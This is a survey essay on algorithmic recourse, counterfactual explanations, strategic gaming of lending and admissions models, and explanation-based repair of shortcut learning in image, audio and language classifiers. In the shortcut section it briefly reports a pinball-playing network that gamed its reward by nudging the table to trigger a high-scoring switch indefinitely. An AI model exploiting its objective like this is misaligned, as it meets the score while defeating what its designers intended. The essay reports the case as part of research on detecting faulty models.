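The researchers decided how much effort each change would take and made it very easy to add activity to a GitHub profile, so the table shows what happens when gaming is easy, not how often gaming is easy. They also conclude that models retrained on the same data are unlikely to accept people who game the original model. That is too strong, since the retrained models still made favourable decisions in most cases here and in nearly all cases in a Covid simulation.

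Advice aimed at acceptance can fail to improve the outcome even if gaming is impossible. In a simulation where every feature was a cause of the target, only 41% to 49% of the people who followed such advice improved. The model accepted anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%, and the least demanding advice raised people's predicted chance just past that threshold.

### What each method must know

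Improvement-focused advice demands the most knowledge.

| Method | Aim | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Inputs the model would accept | The model |
| Causal recourse | An action that leads to acceptance | The model, and how features affect one another |
| Improvement-focused recourse for an individual | An action that leads to a good outcome | The equations that link the features and the target |
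| Improvement-focused recourse for a group of similar people | The same, on average for the group | Which variables affect which, data to estimate the effects, and no hidden common causes |

In the Covid example, someone who knows only that vaccination affects infection and infection affects symptoms can work out that 91% of people would be free of Covid if everyone were vaccinated. Someone who knows the equations can also use the fact that a particular visitor is unvaccinated and has symptoms. Under these equations, the visitor is almost certainly someone vaccination would protect, so her chance of being free of Covid if vaccinated is over 99%.

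Improvement usually brings acceptance too, if the model is accurate for people who have followed the advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup prove that

chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

where γ is the chance of improvement and t the predicted probability above which the model accepts. If γ is 95% and t is 50%, at least 90% of those who follow the advice will get in. For group-level advice, the best ordinary predictor is accurate enough for this to hold. For individual advice, the proof requires a special predictor that also takes into account the person's features before the action.

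Lenders rarely know the equations and can't learn them from data alone. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) constructs two sets of equations that give the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different ones about what would have happened to a particular person. So nobody can generally guarantee recourse for an individual without knowing the true equations, unless the action affects no other features. The paper offers two ways to give advice that will probably work. One averages over many equations that fit the data, assuming a particular kind of noise. The other estimates the average effect of an action on similar people, without assuming any form for the equations. Both require knowing which features affect which.

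Sometimes the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant for whom it cannot be determined from the data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The advice that takes the least effort under either assumption fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both and takes only slightly more effort.

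A strict version of the method gives advice only if it works under every causal structure that fits the data. A relaxed version accepts advice that works under, for example, 80% of them. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 possible structures, the strict version found advice for 341 of 1,000 rejected people, and it worked for 251 of them, meaning that the model then accepted them. The relaxed version found advice for 436 people, but it worked for only 184. All 436 pieces of advice had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, so passing the check did not reliably predict whether advice would work. The relaxed version allowed advice to fail under four of the 20 structures, and the true structure could be one of those four. Advice that also had to improve the outcome, not just the model's decision, would face further uncertainty.

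A lender with limited knowledge could at least restrict its advice to features known to cause default. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) proposes such a rule and shows that it leads to improvement under certain assumptions. The lender could then recommend paying off debt without knowing exactly how much that lowers the risk.

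### The applicant's claim to know what works

One could object that the lender should not choose the applicant's aim for her. She asked how to get the loan, and that depends on the model's output, so she is entitled to know what would change that output. If the model uses irrelevant information, that is the lender's fault, and she should not have to take the more expensive route because of it.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup accept part of this. They distinguish recourse from contesting a decision, which requires an explanation that is true to the model. If a visitor is turned away because her country of origin counted against her in a Covid model, she needs to know the reason, even though she cannot change it. They add that gaming may be justified if a model is used for a morally questionable task. Correcting an error in the lender's records is not gaming, although it also changes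 the score without changing the risk.

Their main reply is that gaming stops working once the lender retrains its model. If many visitors take cough drops, a lack of symptoms becomes weaker evidence that a visitor doesn't have Covid. In their example, a model retrained on equal numbers of old and new records admits only visitors who are both vaccinated and free of symptoms. By the example's numbers, about 13% of the people who followed the advice would get in. The hospital could promise to admit everyone who followed its advice anyway, but this would be a "binding commitment to misclassification".

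This effect can be large. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) fitted a causal model to real college data and simulated admissions based on predicted first-year grades. They again made it easier to change a consequence of the target than a cause. After they retrained the admissions model with a third of the data coming from applicants who had followed the advice, the acceptance rate among such applicants fell by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse but did not change for improvement-focused recourse.

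Retraining a model can make advice fail even when the advice targets a real cause of the outcome. In one invented example, a company accepts programmers who have either a degree or an active GitHub profile, and 55% of those with a degree are qualified. It advises the people it rejects to get a degree. But people without GitHub activity tend to work less independently, and only 18% of the rejected applicants would be qualified after getting a degree. If they make up a fifth of the new data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to 43%. The retrained model then rejects everyone with a degree, including people who already had one. A degree does help people become qualified, but the company could have seen that its advice was bad by estimating the effect on these particular applicants.

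The argument from retraining shows only that gaming a model is unreliable when many people do it. An applicant who reapplies next week may face the same model, and if few people follow the advice, retraining will hardly change how well it works. The argument also doesn't rule out her claim to know how the model works. A better reason for her to care about improvement is that a loan she cannot repay may leave her worse off than a refusal. The lender can respect both interests by telling her which factors its model used and, separately, which steps would make her a safer borrower.

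### Changing the model as well as the advice

A lender can also make gaming less attractive by giving less weight to features that are easy to manipulate. This may reduce accuracy, because such features often predict well until people manipulate them. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score. They simulate a lender giving advice, applicants following it, and the lender retraining its model, and repeat the cycle until the model stops changing. On semi-synthetic loan data and data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, the resulting models performed better than a model that ignored people's responses, and the advantage grew as people responded more strongly.

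Their approach assumes that the lender already knows the causal structure. The advice is still chosen to give the highest predicted score for the least effort, so it leads to improvement only to the extent that the retrained model gives higher scores for improvement. Their proof that the process settles covers only extremely weak responses, although in simulations the process often settled under much stronger ones.

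Checking for cheating may help too. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model in which some institutions offer recourse and try to detect manipulation. With these measures in place, most simulated populations ended up improving instead of faking. When nearly all institutions lacked them, unqualified people faked more, because faking was easier than improving and still got them accepted.

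Where applicants compete for a fixed number of places, good advice can fail even if nobody games the score and the model isn't retrained. Suppose a lender has money for 100 loans and tells everyone it refused how to match the lowest score that got a loan. If 50 of them do so, 150 people are at or above that score for the same 100 loans, and the cut-off rises. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes choosing both who receives advice and what score they should aim for, taking the later cut-off into account. In the paper's experiments, personal targets could make the advice succeed more often than a common target, but following it took more effort.

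### What explanations do to beliefs about causes

This matters less if people treat a counterfactual explanation only as a statement about the model. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people do. They asked 93 participants to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine features, including an advanced degree, expensive clothes and an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these features and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

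For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary. Tešić and Hahn used the recommendation as a measure of causal belief. Hearing the prediction raised expectations but not recommendations. Adding the explanations made recommendations significantly stronger but did not significantly change expectations any further. The explanations therefore seem to have affected what people thought would *cause* a higher salary, not just what they thought was associated with one. Recommendations did not change significantly for a degree or for the choice between the public and private sector, which people already rated highly.

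A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the design but gave half of the participants a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, which do not show what causes a higher salary. For participants who saw explanations, the note added that these were also about correlations. Explanations again strengthened recommendations among participants who did not get the note. Those who read both the explanations and the note made significantly weaker recommendations, no different from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

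These experiments are direct evidence that people take some explanations of a model as facts about the world, which the interviews about credit limits had only suggested. But the effect was small in the first experiment, both experiments used the same nine features, and nobody had to act on the advice. In the second experiment, the prediction alone also strengthened recommendations, so explanations are not the only source of the problem. The note may have worked partly because participants could guess from it what answer the researchers wanted. It also appeared to lower recommendations for almost every feature. A general warning like this makes people more cautious but can't help them identify which features are worth changing.

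People also misjudge what would change the model's output. Four of the nine people whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed assumed that a feature's contribution to the current score showed whether to raise or lower that feature. The contribution does not show this, because a score can rise with a feature up to a point and then fall. More explanation may not help. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, found that people who received counterfactual explanations reported understanding their explanations less well than people who received feature-based ones.

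Günther and colleagues want providers to state what a person may conclude from an explanation. They wrote a sample card for a model trained on German credit data from the time of the Deutschmark. The card advises an applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 DM. It adds that more savings would also work, that her housing makes no difference, and that the advice may fail if she opens a checking account or changes jobs.

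Such a card would help her get this model to approve the loan, but it doesn't show whether having 100 DM in savings would make her more likely to repay it. To include that, the lender would need evidence about what happens to borrowers who start to save.

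## Improving a model with the help of explanations

A refused applicant wants to know what she should change, while the lender's engineers may want to find a fault in the model or plan a more accurate version. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation that describes only the model is enough for the engineers' work.

### Two senses of debugging

A small change to an input can drastically alter an explanation while barely changing the prediction. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) asked whether this is always a defect. Suppose an image model relies partly on background noise, which matters more in some images than in others. Someone debugging the model wants to trace its output back to the inputs exactly, so the explanation should probably include the noise. Someone who also wants to understand the subject of the images needs an explanation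 limited to features that stay relevant across images.

Hancox-Li takes this to mean that unstable explanations are good enough for debugging, which is slightly stronger than the original remark. He replies that an accurate description of the model is enough if "debugging" only means checking that the model computes what its builders think it computes. But if it includes making the next version better, he thinks engineers need evidence that the explanation captures real patterns, because such evidence narrows the range of changes worth trying.

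He says engineers can use it to rework the features, decide what other data to collect, change how the model combines features, and check the model's outputs against a known pattern. In the loan example, if the engineers learn that the postcode term corrects for high northern rents, they could collect each applicant's rent and replace recorded income with income after rent. The present formula scores every northerner as if she paid $30,000 more in rent than a southerner. If the refused applicant lives with relatives and pays only $10,000 more than a southerner, her score should be 0.20 − 0.002 × 30 + 0.10 = 0.24, and she should get the loan. Engineers who thought the postcode term meant that northerners default more often might have bought unemployment figures instead and learned nothing about rent.

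The formula also adds 0.10 to the score of anyone who owes $20,000, whatever they earn. That debt is half the annual income of someone who earns $40,000 but only a fifth for someone who earns $100,000. If debts really are harder to repay on a low income, the engineers could use the ratio of debt to income. If they know that extra debt never makes repayment easier, they can check that no applicant's score falls as their debt rises.

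A feature is worth keeping if it improves predictions for the lender's future applicants, even if it has no causal effect on default. This includes suppressor variables such as postcode. If the engineers deleted the postcode term because northerners don't default more often, but didn't change the rest of the formula, the refused applicant's score would drop to 0.22 even though her risk had not changed. To improve the model, they need to know which associations will hold where they plan to use it.

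### One cycle of improvement

Many of the faults that explanations have exposed are cases of *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the target in the training data but not in other settings. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), neural networks tend to learn simple features, such as a watermark, before complicated ones. Test data often contain the same shortcut, so test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

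In one experiment, they found and repaired a fault in a network. They took 1,000 photographs of celebrities, half of whom were smiling, and added a watermark to each. The watermark was mostly opaque on 98% of the smiling faces and mostly transparent on 98% of the others. A network trained on 800 of the photographs classified 94% of the remaining 200 correctly. On 19,400 test photographs, in which smiles and opaque watermarks were unrelated, it classified only 51.3% correctly.

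The repair had four steps:

1. *Explain.* A program altered each photograph until the network changed its answer. In some cases it left the mouth alone and made the watermark more opaque.
2. *Compare with what people know.* Anyone who knows what a smile is can see that such a face is still not smiling.
3. *Intervene.* The researchers added these altered photographs to the training data with their original labels, which weakened the link between watermarks and smiles. They then retrained the last layer of the network.
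4. *Retest under changed conditions.* On the test photographs, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. For the combination of smile and watermark that the network handled worst, it rose from 7.3% to 51.2%.

The explanation had to reflect what the model used, because one that left out the watermark for having nothing to do with smiling would have hidden the fault. But nothing inside the network shows that watermarks are irrelevant to smiles. Recognising this requires knowledge of the world, just as seeing the danger in the pneumonia model's rule about asthma required knowledge of hospitals.

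In the experiment, Delzer and Bender used a second network in place of the human judge, which they had trained on photographs without the misleading link. Anyone who had those photographs could have trained the original model on them, so the result shows how well the method passes on an expert's knowledge when one is available.

### Horses, aeroplanes and chest X-rays

Shortcuts also occur in data that nobody has tampered with. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two image classifiers, a neural network and one based on an older technique, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the pixels, to draw a heatmap for each picture. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider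 for the neural network, but for the older technique they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a previously unnoticed tag naming their source.

The researchers then edited the pictures to check the heatmaps. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". Such checks are important because heatmaps can highlight a mark whether or not a network has learned to use it, as happened with the watermarked pictures of cats and dogs.

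The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it when they used a program to group similar heatmaps, and one group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the padding.

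Even from a clear explanation, engineers can't tell whether a strategy is a fault they should correct, because that depends on what they want the model to do. In the same study, a network that played a pinball video game ignored the flippers. It moved the ball to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the table so that the ball triggered the switch indefinitely. This scores very well in the video game, but a real pinball machine would shut down after a few hard shoves.

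Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect Covid in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such models with similar data. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

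The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the image edges or the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of Covid moved in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

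In this study, testing on outside data revealed a problem, and the explanations helped to identify both the problem and a remedy, which was to collect positive and negative images in the same way and from the kind of patients the system would serve.

These cases count partly against Hancox-Li, who expects explanations shared by several models to narrow the search for improvements most. With the horses, the disagreement between two models was the useful clue. With the X-rays, simpler models lost as much performance on outside data as the complex ones. If they all relied on the same markings, their explanations would have agreed without containing any information about Covid. Engineers do need facts about the world to make a better model, as Hancox-Li argues, but those facts need not come from the explanation. In all these cases, an explanation of the model was enough because people already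 knew what smiles, horses and lungs look like.

### Training a model to have the right reasons

Instead of repairing a finished model, engineers can build their knowledge into its training. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a method he developed with Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez. An expert marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and training then minimises, in simplified form,

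loss = prediction error + λ × Σ (A × gradient)² + penalty on large weights

A is 1 for the marked parts of an input and 0 for the rest. The gradient measures how strongly the model's output responds to each part, and λ sets how heavily the method penalizes wrong reasons relative to wrong answers.

Ross tried it on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square identified the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the network did as well on the test images as the same kind of network trained on digits without squares, which scored 96%.

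Marking parts of the input as irrelevant can also reduce the number of training examples a model needs. In an artificial task with tiny coloured images, either of two rules gave the right answer, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. When Ross marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. When he marked the corners as irrelevant instead, accuracy fell unless there were many examples, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn. Directing a model to a valid rule therefore doesn't always help it learn with fewer examples.

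*Find-another-explanation*, a variant of the method, needs no marks. It trains a model, identifies the inputs that most affect its predictions, penalises reliance on those inputs, and trains again. This produces a series of models that rely on different features, and an expert picks the one with the best reasons. For the digits with grey squares, the second model already matched the accuracy on plain digits. Having many accurate models is an advantage here, as Rudin argued, provided someone can tell good reasons from bad ones. The expert can't choose by accuracy on similar data, because the model that relies on the squares does best wherever the squares reveal the digit.

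*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports a newer way of training on given reasons. On three data sets with strong misleading features, this method produced more accurate models than either a gradient penalty or training without explanations. All these methods depend on the quality of the expert's marks. If a credit expert marked postcode as irrelevant because northerners default no more often than southerners, the loan model would get worse.

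### Faults that nobody suspects

In many of these experiments, the researchers had planted the fault and knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help people who don't know where to look. They planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They define a spurious signal as one with no meaningful connection to the process behind the task, and add that only domain expertise can establish this.

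One study compared hand X-ray models that relied on the tag with models that did not. It scored the similarity of heatmaps from 0 to 1, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high.

| What they compared | Similarity, four heatmap methods |
|---|---|
| Heatmap of a faulty model for a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Heatmap of a sound model for a tagged X-ray, and the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
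| Heatmaps of a faulty and a sound model for X-rays without the tag | 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods, 0.75 for the fourth |

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the tag can look at heatmaps of tagged X-rays and see the tag highlighted, but a sound model's heatmaps may look much the same. Without that suspicion, the engineer may look only at X-rays that have no tag. The low similarity in the last row means that the faulty model's heatmaps often looked different from the sound model's, but an engineer normally has no sound version of the model for comparison. For the blurred background, the methods were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

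Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for faulty models was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations may have made people a little more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the models, and with one kind the median was also 3 for sound models. Among people who had been warned, only one method lowered the median for faulty models to 2. That method tests whether a model responds to a concept that the user names, so it only works for people who can name the shortcut.

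However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to compare explanation methods and argued that some may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Other researchers have tried to make the search for shortcuts less dependent on luck. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan have people mark what should matter in each image, then measure how often a model's most important pixel falls inside the marked area. They trained a model on images of digits next to a square whose colour revealed the answer. The model got 99.6% right when the colours matched the digits and 46.1% when they did not. Its most important pixel lay on the digit in 4.8% of images, compared with 69.9% for a model trained with random colours.

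This method doesn't require anyone to guess that the square is the problem. But it cannot catch a shortcut inside the marked area, such as one hospital's stain, which colours both healthy and cancerous tissue. It is also unclear what score should cause concern, since even the sound model missed the digit in three out of ten images.

In 2026, researchers began using language models for more of the search. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that extracts the parts of recordings that best explain a classifier's decisions. Several AI models describe these clips in words, and a language model looks for recurring themes. The method reliably found shortcuts the classifiers had learned, such as using laughter to predict applause. The researchers had chosen the recordings so that they knew which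 shortcuts were present, which means the results are not yet evidence that the method can find faults nobody anticipated.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for superficial patterns without using heatmaps. A language model reads training texts and proposes patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run on any text. The system keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in the data. It then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes.

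The rewriting step separates the patterns in the data from those the model uses. The researchers applied it to two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns associated with the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on one of the most strongly associated patterns, which multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten. An engineer who had examined only the data would have tried to fix a fault that neither model had.

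For film reviews, the system found words that were clearly associated with positive or negative labels, but removing them hardly changed the classifier's answers. Ravuru and Srivastava welcome this result because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is supposed to judge. The rewritten reviews presumably expressed the same opinion in other words, so the result doesn't show that the classifier ignored sentiment.

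### Removing features from inside a language model

Faults are hardest to correct when every training example fits both the right rule and the wrong one. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, created such a case with short biographies. They trained a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men, and all the nurses were women.

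They broke down the model's internal activity into features that people can interpret and found 67 that contributed to the classifier's decisions. They read examples of text that activated each one and switched off the 55 they judged unrelated to the person's profession. Many of these 55 responded to words associated with women. They then trained the classifier further on the same biographies. The table shows its performance on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

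| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although Marks and colleagues never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor to correct it. People supplied the missing information, because they knew that gender does not define a profession. The irrelevant features were easy to recognise, which helped. When the researchers tried individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none and gave up on that version. They tested only one simple task, on a model that is tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't show that people could sort the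 features of a large model as successfully.

### Explanations against other methods

Delzer and Bender compared three repair methods that use explanation techniques with two that do not, *Group DRO* and *deep feature reweighting*. Group DRO puts more weight on whichever group has the largest errors, and deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. The tasks included recognising smiles, hair colour, cancer in tissue from two hospitals, and the growth stage of ovarian follicles. The shortcut fitted 98% of the examples in both classes in the "strong" versions of the tasks, but only half of the examples in one class in the "weak" versions. The figures are accuracies averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut.

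| Task | Before repair | Best method without explanations | Best method with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares, strong | 51.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Artificial squares, weak | 68.1% | 77.1% | 92.4% |
| Smiles, strong | 51.3% | 57.5% | 79.6% |
| Smiles, weak | 59.4% | 64.0% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, strong | 72.7% | 73.1% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair, weak | 76.2% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancer, strong | 55.3% | 72.6% | 81.3% |
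| Cancer, weak | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.5% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

Explanation-based methods came first in eight of the nine cases, but the comparison favours them. The table shows the best of three such methods but the best of only two others. Deep feature reweighting had just 32 images to learn from in every task except the follicles. For the follicles, the one data set with a natural shortcut, it had 372 images and came within 1.2 percentage points of the winner, on a test set of only about 150 images.

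Four of the five methods also require someone to label which examples contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels by sorting heatmaps automatically, the method that had exposed the padding on aeroplane pictures. The labels were too poor to use in four of the nine cases. So explanations seem more dependable for correcting a shortcut that someone has identified than for finding one.

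### Improving a model without explaining it

Engineers can improve a model without any explanation by collecting more data, trying many variants, and keeping whichever does best on data held out of training. This is the strongest objection to Hancox-Li's argument, because nobody has to know why a variant is better.

Ravuru and Srivastava's results partly support the objection. On a test where overlapping words lead to wrong answers, BERT scored about 52%, and the best correction raised this to 65%. RoBERTa, which has stronger pretraining, scored 74% without any correction, so replacing the model helped more than correcting it. But stronger pretraining did not remove every shortcut. In a toxic-comment classification task, where mentions of groups such as religious minorities can mislead a model, RoBERTa's lowest accuracy for any group was 56%, slightly below BERT's 59%. Correction raised RoBERTa's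 to 72%.

An explanation, like a scientific hypothesis, saves more when each trial is expensive. Suppose the lender's engineers want to find out which of 20 features to drop. They can remove each in turn, keep the best result, and repeat with the features that are left, which takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 training runs. At a minute each, the runs would take three and a half hours, so an explanation that narrowed the list to three features would hardly help. If each run cost $10,000, the full search would cost up to $2.1 million, while testing each of those three features once would cost $30,000.

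Trials that are easy to run don't help if the held-out data contain the same shortcut. The smile detector got 94% of its held-out photographs right, but the held-out set contained only two photographs of each rare combination of smile and watermark. In the biographies, gender and profession matched every time, so no search on those data could have shown which one the classifier should use. A few biographies of male nurses would have exposed the fault, but someone first has to think of looking for them, and an explanation can provide that hint. The lender also can't use held-out testing to judge whether rent records are worth buying before it has any, but an explanation that points to rents could justify paying for a small sample.

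People can sometimes check the data for shortcuts directly, without explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that use only image sharpness or contrast to tell Covid X-rays from others. If one of them does better than chance, the data contain that shortcut, regardless of which model is later trained on them. The programs found both shortcuts in one public collection and neither in three others that medical professionals had assembled. This method finds only the shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

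Testing in a new hospital is a stronger check, but it can miss shortcuts that exist there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that their X-ray models relied on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative images in both data sets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in images from either source, which would help to predict Covid wherever more men than women have it. Part of the models' remaining success on outside images may therefore have had nothing to do with the lungs. The researchers could not have discovered this from the test scores alone, and the heatmaps revealed it only because they knew which parts of an X-ray radiologists use to look for Covid.
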